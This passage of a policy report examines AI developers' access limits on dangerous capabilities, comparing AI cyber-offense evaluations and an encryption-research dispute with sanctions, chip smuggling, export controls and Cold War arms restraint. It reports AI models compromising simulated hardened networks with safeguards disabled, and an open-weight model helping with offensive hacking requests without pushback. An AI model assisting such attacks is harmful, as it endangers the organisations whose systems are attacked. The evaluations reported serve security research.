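GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks. In AISI's comparison, it scored slightly higher on isolated expert tasks, 71.4% against 68.6%, gentic.news reported. AISI inferred that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's decision therefore kept the capability among its selected users only until a competitor finished its own model. After that, outsiders' access also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

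Anthropic's partners stayed ahead for longer than the GPT-5.5 result alone suggests. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which the partners also had, finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. By July, the best closed models on public sale had matched or slightly beaten that, with 6 and 7 successes out of 10, according to TechInformed.

The more important date for defenders is 27 July (Forkast), when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From then on, nobody could vet K3's users. In a joint test, the British and American institutes found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems, as AISI had found with Mythos Preview. But K3 was less reliable. It averaged 17 steps, closer to Opus 4.6's result in April than to Mythos Preview's.

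Open-weight models lag in hacking by an estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautioned that the newer estimate was weak evidence of how fast open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 partly repeated that jump in less than four months.

A head start of that length is useful to a software maker that can find a flaw, repair it and distribute the update in weeks, but much less useful to a public service. The British government, which had unusually good access, was still exploring its options 45 days before K3's weights came out. A country with neither access nor a testing institute benefited mainly through whatever repairs American companies sent it.

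### From weak networks to strong ones

By December AISI had a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to hold up for a lot longer.

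AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public gets. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, Anthropic had withheld a model in April that sometimes broke into a weakly defended network, and eight months later OpenAI was selling one that, without its safeguards, broke into a hardened network every time it finished a run.

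OpenAI released a model with this ability, arguing that withholding the dangerous answers is enough and lets ordinary customers use the rest of the model. If open-weight developers match GPT-6 Astra after AISI's lag of four to seven months, a model with no effective safeguards would have this skill between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because nobody knows whether the lag will hold for a jump this large. Organisations with hardened networks can still use it for planning, and many of them will not have replaced their equipment by then.

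An honest defender can be at a disadvantage even before then. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive requests without pushback in the joint test. An unverified security worker who asks GPT-6 Astra to demonstrate a flaw may get a refusal. The worker can download K3 too, but it's the weaker model. Verification solves this for those who can pass it, so the disadvantage falls on small firms and on defenders in places that American companies don't serve or don't know well.

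### What Moonshot could remove from its own model

Kimi K3 was relatively poor at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The Decoder suggests this may be due to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Safeguards stopped American models from writing exploits, so their outputs would have contained none for K3 to learn from. If so, American use limits weakened a Chinese model as a side effect.

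Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November, 100 days after K3's. K3 had scored 33% on a hacking test. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the new model's training data, which cut its score on the same test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal reversed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain from further training.

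The removal probably did so little because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity comes directly from its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of realistic coding tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. A developer that leaves out examples of attacks still has to give its model the understanding of software that customers pay for.

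Moonshot had few other choices because it planned to publish the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) praises the company for frankly describing how it measured and reduced the ability, which is unusual at a model's launch. Even after the reduction, the freely available model had more than twice its predecessor's score. Of the limits that selective developers tried in 2026, this one applied equally to honest and dishonest users, and it protected outsiders least.

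### The cryptography dispute

In December 2026 the question shifted from who holds the models to who holds the knowledge. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had been telling the American government since the summer that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break the encryption protecting bank payments, passwords and private messages. The developers had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

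The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. It also wanted them to confine any later work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles a secret regulatory regime. In effect, the state was limiting access without the public's knowledge.

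The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December from official notices that were somewhat inconsistent. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks.

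This secrecy harms defenders less than withholding Mythos Preview does. Glasswing's partners needed the model to find flaws they did not know about, but a bank can protect itself here by switching to the post-quantum standards, which are already public, without learning how the old methods fail. The companies also have little to gain from publishing a method that attackers could use against everyone who has not yet switched.

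Allied governments do lose some information about urgency. The joint statement names no affected algorithm, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) argues that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly held only by two companies and the officials they consult. An allied government deciding which systems to replace first has to trust the judgment of American officials, who issued two notices that differed in tone.

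The NSA's strongest reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and that the companies handle their own security. Restricting access to a finding lowers that risk, but a pause would eliminate it for findings that haven't been made. A pause could also protect encrypted messages that a hostile state has already recorded, which later encryption upgrades won't protect.

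Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposed slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in support of testing their models early, and add that American labs are not the only research labs. Her argument resembles the Pentagon's complaint about use limits, because a pause would bind only the companies that agree to it, although here a government agency is asking for the restraint.

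The joint statement supports her on the facts. Two companies independently found such weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third developer with a comparable model could find them too. A pause would then gain time only until that happened, and would leave defenders with less warning. The NSA's position is stronger if Chinese labs are further behind in mathematical research than in hacking, where Kimi K3 took less than four months to match part of what Mythos Preview could do.

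How much time defenders need is also uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their switch to post-quantum methods by several years, to the first half of 2027, and will finish critical systems sooner. Few organisations have as much expertise or advance warning. A hospital or ministry that takes until 2029 would be exposed for well over a year if a rival repeated the discovery as quickly as K3 followed Mythos Preview.

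## What do sanctions and export controls show about leakage and substitution?

Governments have withheld goods from rivals for far longer than AI companies have withheld models. An export control requires sellers to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. Like an access limit, it mostly excludes particular buyers, but customs officers and prosecutors enforce it. If goods leak anyway, a company's terms of service probably can't do better on their own. However, a company can switch off a model it hosts, while an exporter can't recall chips it has already shipped.

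### Russian imports since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and dozens of other governments banned exports of dual-use technology, industrial goods and luxuries to Russia. European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, then rose sharply. In *The Eurasian roundabout*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023) suspected that traders were using these countries to get round the sanctions.

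Their expanded study, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), tests this with monthly records of individual products from 2017 to 2023. It compares sanctioned goods with other goods, Russia and its neighbours with the rest of the world, and the months before the sanctions with those after. An economic boom in Kazakhstan would raise imports of every kind, so an extra rise in sanctioned goods points to evasion.

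Exports from the EU and Britain to Russia more than halved. Their exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours rose by 20–45% relative to other goods. The new routes took two to four months to appear. Overall, the rerouted trade made up for only about 10% of the fall in direct exports, but for hundreds of products it replaced a much larger share.

Many of the goods never reached Russia's neighbours. European customs offices recorded exports that Kazakh or Armenian customs never recorded as imports, presumably because the goods were shipped through Russia and stayed there. This gap exceeded $2 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. For dual-use goods, it shrank somewhat after the EU restricted their transit through Russia in February 2023. Rerouting was also less common for products that depend on bank finance, which suggests that banks' own checks help prevent it.

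*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) separates leakage from substitution using Russian customs records that name the trademark on each shipment. A German machine sold to Russia by a Hong Kong trader is leakage, while a Chinese machine bought in its place is substitution. For industrial and dual-use goods, intermediaries had replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in Western brands by 2023, and brands from neutral countries had replaced a further 23–40%.

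Russia therefore recovered roughly 43–60% of this trade by value. The records leave out most goods that entered through the customs union, so the true share is probably a little higher. But a substitute may be worse than the original, and Russian importers paid higher prices, which rose about 25% more for Western-branded goods than for neutral brands.

Some Western companies went further than the law required and announced that they were leaving Russia. Their withdrawal is a closer parallel to a developer limit than the sanctions are, because it was voluntary. Imports of their goods fell more than imports from companies that stayed or stalled. But intermediaries offset part of this effect by handling a larger share of the withdrawing companies' remaining trade, and prices rose more.

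### What the parts in Russian weapons show

*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report for the Kyiv School of Economics' research institute, covers 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs most, including microchips and computer-controlled machine tools. Russian imports of these goods fell by more than half in value and have not recovered, although a wartime industry needs more of them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

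Russia also pays China far more than China's other customers do. The premium reached about 300% in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much. Some of this may reflect higher-quality goods or smaller orders, since Russia already paid extra in 2021. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices stayed below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently.

In 2023, Russia's imports of the goods most used on the battlefield were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement*, a summary of an earlier report by the same institute. Almost half of those imports came from companies based in the sanctioning countries and reached Russia through other countries.

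The evidence from Russian weapons is less encouraging than the trade totals. Re: Russia (2024) reported that by early 2024 Ukrainian officials had catalogued almost 2,800 foreign parts from these weapons, 72% of them made by American producers and 4% by Chinese ones. Russia meanwhile raised its missile output from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 by the end of 2023. According to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*, the Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO examined a Russian ballistic missile and found that Russia has replaced simpler parts but still relies on foreign ones for precise signal processing.

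Russia could double its missile output partly because it was still importing almost as many battlefield goods in 2023 as before the sanctions. Even a small leak can supply a factory that the government prioritizes, and the shortage then falls on civilian industry and less urgent projects.

The controls clearly leaked, but whether they failed depends on what governments wanted from them. They made components scarcer and more expensive but did not stop Russia from building missiles, and nobody knows how many it would have built with free access to Western parts. Facon (2026), in *The Russian arms industry and sanctions between resilience and degradation*, argues that sanctions added to older problems, such as a shortage of skilled workers and difficulty designing equipment not derived from Soviet models. These effects appear slowly and are hard to separate from the industry's own faults.

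A country recovers more of its lost trade when other goods can easily replace the forbidden ones. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates the unrecovered share for several classes of goods. It calculates the figure for crude oil from trade flows, but its figure for specialised goods is a rougher judgement.

| What the sanctions cut off | Share recovered | Main way round |
|---|---|---|
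| Russian crude oil | 90–95% | New buyers in Asia and Oceania |
| Industrial and dual-use goods of Western brands | 43–60% | Neutral brands, then intermediaries |
| Specialised machinery and inputs | 20–50% | Other suppliers, where any exist |

These shares correspond to s in the loss formula. A language model that summarises documents is closer to oil, since several companies sell something equivalent. A model with unique capabilities is more like a specialised machine, but only until a competitor catches up. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview in a few weeks.

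### Smuggled AI chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smuggling soon followed. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate extrapolates from known cases of smuggling by two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a cloud company abroad, buy large lots directly from server makers and send some of the chips on to China.

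CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Chinese sellers told reporters they labelled shipments as tea or toys. The likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the US government spent in a year on enforcing all its export controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) updates the estimate through the end of 2025 using two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations, discounts doubtful allegations and allows for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the volume each sells. Combining the two gives a median equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

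The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about a third of China's AI total but only 3% of the world's, so China had roughly 9% of the world total, smuggled chips included. The controls therefore leaked badly but still left China with much less computing power than it could probably have bought in an open market. Substitution was weak at first. CNAS notes that by 2025 only 2 of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

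In the largest prosecution so far, the US charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment alleges that he helped set up dummy servers for a government inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. A co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges against him (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The company is not a defendant.

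Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the remaining 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but no court has established this.

### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has both loosened and tightened its policy on these chips in the same year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if total shipments of a product to China don't exceed 50% of what its maker has shipped to American customers, an American laboratory tests the chips first, and the buyer screens remote users. The Information's *U.S.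 Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a firm could find it easier to get an H200 shipped to Shanghai than to its own subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May that such subsidiaries still needed licences wherever they were, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

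Renting remained an obvious gap because Chinese companies could generally use restricted chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly that of 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

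The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary's finding that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Honest buyers there will have to wait for licences because of what others did. Smuggling may also shift to other places. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

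### Starlink terminals on the Russian side

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. SpaceX doesn't sell it in Russia and says it does no business with the Russian military. But in February 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russian troops were using it along the front. Dealers and volunteers had bought terminals in third countries, including the United Arab Emirates, activated them on foreign accounts and carried them to the army.

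SpaceX could refuse Starlink service inside Russia. Blocking Russian forces in occupied Ukraine was harder, because their terminals were often only a few kilometres from Ukrainian ones, and cutting off the whole area would have cut off Ukrainian soldiers too. By January 2026 Russia was also mounting terminals on attack drones so that operators could steer them by video far behind the front.

In early February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX began allowing only Starlink terminals on an approved register to work in Ukraine, and SpaceX also cut off terminals moving at the speed of a drone. Russian military bloggers soon complained of broken command links. Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres over five days in mid-February, according to an Agence France-Presse analysis of maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought Ukrainian forces had probably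 exploited the shutdown, although it can't have been the only reason for their success.

Some Ukrainian units lost service under the whitelist until they registered their donated terminals. Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were trying to get Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and Russian units fell back on other radio links and cables. Even so, the whitelist deprived Russian troops of a service they had relied on for about two years, without anyone having to find the smuggled terminals.

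For two years the restriction had mostly stopped people who obeyed it. Then in 2026 the supplier began to check who was using the service as well as where. Anthropic faces a similar problem with fraudulent accounts, but its job is harder because it has customers in many countries and no government to confirm who most of them are, as Ukraine could for users in one country.

### Satellites without American parts

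Substitution is easier to see in industries where the United States led and then refused to sell. In the mid-1990s, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and two American manufacturers helped investigate why. Congress feared their help would improve Chinese missiles. Starting in March 1999, a 1998 law put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons, even for sales to allies.

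European manufacturers had to follow those rules whenever they used American components, so they designed satellites without them. The company now called Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites it described as free of parts covered by American weapons-export rules. China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, on its own rocket in 2007. By one widely cited estimate, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008.

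The export rules probably explain only part of the decline. Demand for satellites slumped after the telecommunications bubble burst, and European companies were getting better at building them anyway. But the rules gave buyers a reason to avoid American suppliers, since they could buy a European satellite without waiting months for State Department approval.

The substitute also involved some leakage, because Aeroflex, an American component maker, had wrongly classified some of its parts as exempt. Aeroflex agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million in penalties, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the product line. By then Congress had allowed the president to loosen the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to ordinary export controls in 2014, though the ban on sending them to China remained.

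For fifteen years, a restriction aimed at China did much of its damage to the United States. The American armed forces could still buy any satellite they wanted, so the restriction hurt manufacturers, and harmed the state only to the extent that it needed a healthy industry. China lost access to American satellites but got European ones, at least for a while.

### Armed drones

Armed drones followed a similar course, but the refused customers were often American partners. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among supplier countries, members rarely export drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The United States applied this to its Predator and Reaper drones, and for years it sold armed ones only to Britain. China, which is not a member, began exporting armed drones in 2011. Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought them.

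Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found in *Who's Prone to Drone?* that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after China entered the market. According to data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

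The Chinese drones were only partial replacements. In 2019 an American inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4 drones fully ready for missions. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. The American refusal still left a buyer that needed a dependable aircraft worse off, even though it got an armed drone.

The United States loosened its limits on drone exports in stages. It made commercial drone sales easier in 2018, decided in 2020 to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour more leniently, and in 2025 began to review large drones much as it reviews crewed aircraft. Rivals had already built up customers, training programmes and spare-parts contracts before these changes. Turkey, a NATO ally that had also tried to buy armed drones from the United States, had meanwhile developed its own and sold its Bayraktar TB2 to more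 than 30 countries.

This history fits the critics' claim better than most. The countries that asked openly were refused their first choice, and a country that had made no such promise sold to them instead. The American armed forces still flew Reapers throughout, so the United States lost sales and influence over how its partners fought, but no firepower of its own. A developer's use limit, by contrast, restricts the military of the developer's own country. The parallel is closer for allies, because a partner that can't buy an American model on acceptable terms may turn to a Chinese one, and Chinese models, unlike the drones, are often free to download.

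### When other countries undo a restriction

Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) distinguishes two motives for helping a sanctioned country. Some governments give aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union and later Venezuela did for Cuba, while private firms trade for profit. Profit-seeking trade tends to run through open commercial hubs, many of them friendly to the country that imposed the sanctions. For years, American goods reached Iran through Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates.

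Early's pattern also fits the recent cases. China has both motives for supplying Russia. AI chips are smuggled through Singapore and Malaysia, whose governments are not hostile to the United States. Limiting Chinese companies' access is difficult for the same reason, since the subsidiary that opens an account may be in a friendly country and do ordinary business there.

Larger sanctions coalitions can still leak. Daniel Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that joint sanctions often break down because countries agree to them and then let their own firms trade with the target. Joint sanctions hold better when an international organisation helps enforce the agreement.

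The main Cold War example was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members and kept common lists of restricted goods, though it had no treaty. To sell a listed item as an exception, a member needed the consent of all the others, so when one country refused a sale, a competitor in another member country did not automatically get it.

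CoCom's export controls leaked too. Between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for ship propellers, with control equipment from Norway's Kongsberg. American officials said this helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The Soviet Union also stole designs and copied Western computers. But it remained years behind in microelectronics, in part because copying a computer did not give it the factories and suppliers needed to mass-produce the next one.

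CoCom worked as well as it did because its members made most of the world's advanced equipment and feared the same opponent. The United States had less success when it went further than its allies would. In 1982 it tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but its allies refused to cooperate and it withdrew the measures within months. CoCom closed in 1994 and was replaced by the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, agree on lists of controlled goods but cannot veto each other's sales.

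Controls similar to CoCom's still apply to chipmaking machines, which come mostly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls in 2023, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced type of lithography machine. AI models have no such bottleneck, because China makes capable ones of its own.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

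Smugglers have to divert chips shipment by shipment, whereas a single leak can give a rival an entire AI model. If smugglers have a 10% chance of diverting each of 100 consignments, the rival gets a tenth of the chips on average and has to take the same risks again next year. If 100 people have access to a model's weights and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rival can then copy the file almost for free, and seizing one copy doesn't affect the others.

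A chip control can work well if it is 90% effective, but a model's weights have to be kept almost perfectly secret. Higher prices also matter less for models than for physical goods. Russia keeps paying extra for each machine tool, but a military that obtains a model's weights pays only for the computers that run it.

American law has mostly left this problem to the companies. In January 2025 BIS added a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not open-weight models. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the export classification for model weights and tightened the controls on chips.

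That division makes some sense because models need chips. Compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit in the memory of 16 H200 chips, or two ordinary servers. Two servers are easy to smuggle, so chip controls can't stop a military laboratory from running a copy for its own staff. Training the next model or serving an entire army takes thousands of chips, and at that scale the cost, delay and risk of smuggling start to matter.

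## Has one-sided arms restraint been returned by the other side?

Export controls try to keep a weapon from a rival. A state can also give up a weapon and hope its rival does the same, as both the United States and the Soviet Union tried during the Cold War. If critics of developer limits are right about unilateral restraint, the record should show one side holding back while the other carried on.

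The other side has sometimes returned one-sided arms restraint. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares three episodes: the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, a Soviet pause in nuclear testing from 1985, and the nuclear cuts of 1991. Two other episodes are an earlier pause in nuclear testing and the American halt in making chemical weapons.

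| Who held back | What it gave up | What the rival did | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1958 | Nuclear tests | Stopped testing that autumn, until Moscow resumed in 1961 | Ban on all but underground tests, 1963 |
| United States, 1969 | All biological weapons | Backed a treaty, and secretly expanded its own programme | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
| United States, 1969–1987 | Making chemical weapons | Went on making them | Two-sided deal in 1990, global ban in 1993 |
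| Soviet Union, 1985–1987 | Nuclear tests | Carried out more than 20 tests | Two older treaties on test size took effect in 1990 |
| United States, 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Announced similar cuts eight days later | None on these weapons |

### Biological weapons and the 1972 treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease, even those meant only to incapacitate. He kept research on defences such as vaccines. In February 1970 the White House extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon didn't make these decisions conditional on Soviet action, and he doesn't seem to have warned Moscow beforehand. The army began destroying its stocks in July 1971. The press covered the destruction widely, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted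 plant.

Nixon had several reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's history of the decision, which Bidgood and Revill draw on, describes a report by the president's science advisers that concluded the weapons were slow to act, unreliable in the field, unpredictable in their effects and hard to store. The government was also under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and one petition by scientists had 5,000 signatures. Officials worried about proliferation too. A nuclear power gains if nobody has a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons, and the CIA had judged in 1964 that even many less developed countries could acquire biological weapons.

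Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, four months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union insisted that the treaty also ban chemical weapons, but the United States refused. After Nixon spoke, Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and would not make any, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. In March 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint ban, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

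It is hard to say how much of this Nixon caused. Bidgood and Revill credit him with creating momentum, and American diplomats were reporting signs of a Soviet shift by August 1970. But the British proposal came first, and both superpowers seem to have treated the treaty as a step toward nuclear talks that mattered more to them. They also weakened it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, says they removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, partly because it found the controls inadequate.

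### The secret Soviet programme

France had good reason to worry. Leitenberg told Congress that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its offensive programme at the end of 1971, after agreeing the text but before signing it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The new programme used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains.

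The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Moscow denied the programme until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that it had existed.

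Moscow's reasons for this are less certain, because the government documents from the time are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the programme's civilian branch, some of whom defected, and even its managers weren't cleared to learn about decisions at the top. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet biology lagged badly, and that scientists won money for genetic engineering by promising weapons. American restraint doesn't seem to have been a necessary cause, because the Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one.

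However, the United States may have undermined its own signal. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false stories about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent falsely told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

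Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who co-wrote a history of the Soviet programme, as saying that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the same book, says the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet leaders already held. Leitenberg was firmer before Congress in 2014, concluding from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He added that Soviet party papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. However, papers written some fifteen years after a decision are poor evidence of what prompted it.

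Honest American assurances might have failed too. Sergei Rogov, who headed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Soviet military would not have believed them, whatever the Americans did to prove them.

This is the best historical case for the critics of developer limits. The United States gave up its biological weapons and kept to the treaty, while the Soviet Union signed it and violated it for two decades. But the American loss was small. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the United States apart from Alaska, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The danger fell mainly on Europe and China, which were within range. American allies would have been safer if the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty, but it isn't clear that an American stock of anthrax would have protected them.

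The American biological weapons programme probably helped the Soviet one more than its cancellation did. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in American work before 1969. The Pentagon carelessly published technical details of its bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviet Union apparently copied them.

Western governments could cite the convention but had no means under it to enforce compliance. American and British leaders and officials unsuccessfully pressed the Soviet government to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Yeltsin then agreed to let foreign inspectors into military laboratories, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified.

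### Two pauses in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs. The two Western governments went ahead with their tests, then offered to pause from 31 October, when talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. Moscow had resumed testing and continued until early November. For nearly three years after that, none of the three governments tested, although no treaty required them to stop.

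At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb on 1 September. More than 50 others followed by early November, including the most powerful ever, at about 50 megatons. A campaign of that size takes months to prepare. The United States resumed testing underground within about two weeks but didn't test in the atmosphere until April 1962. Moscow could point out that France, an American ally outside the pause, had begun testing in 1960.

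The United States lost several months by keeping to the testing pause, but it kept its nuclear deterrent. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. He announced treaty negotiations in the same speech, so he wasn't relying on the promise alone. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed only underground tests.

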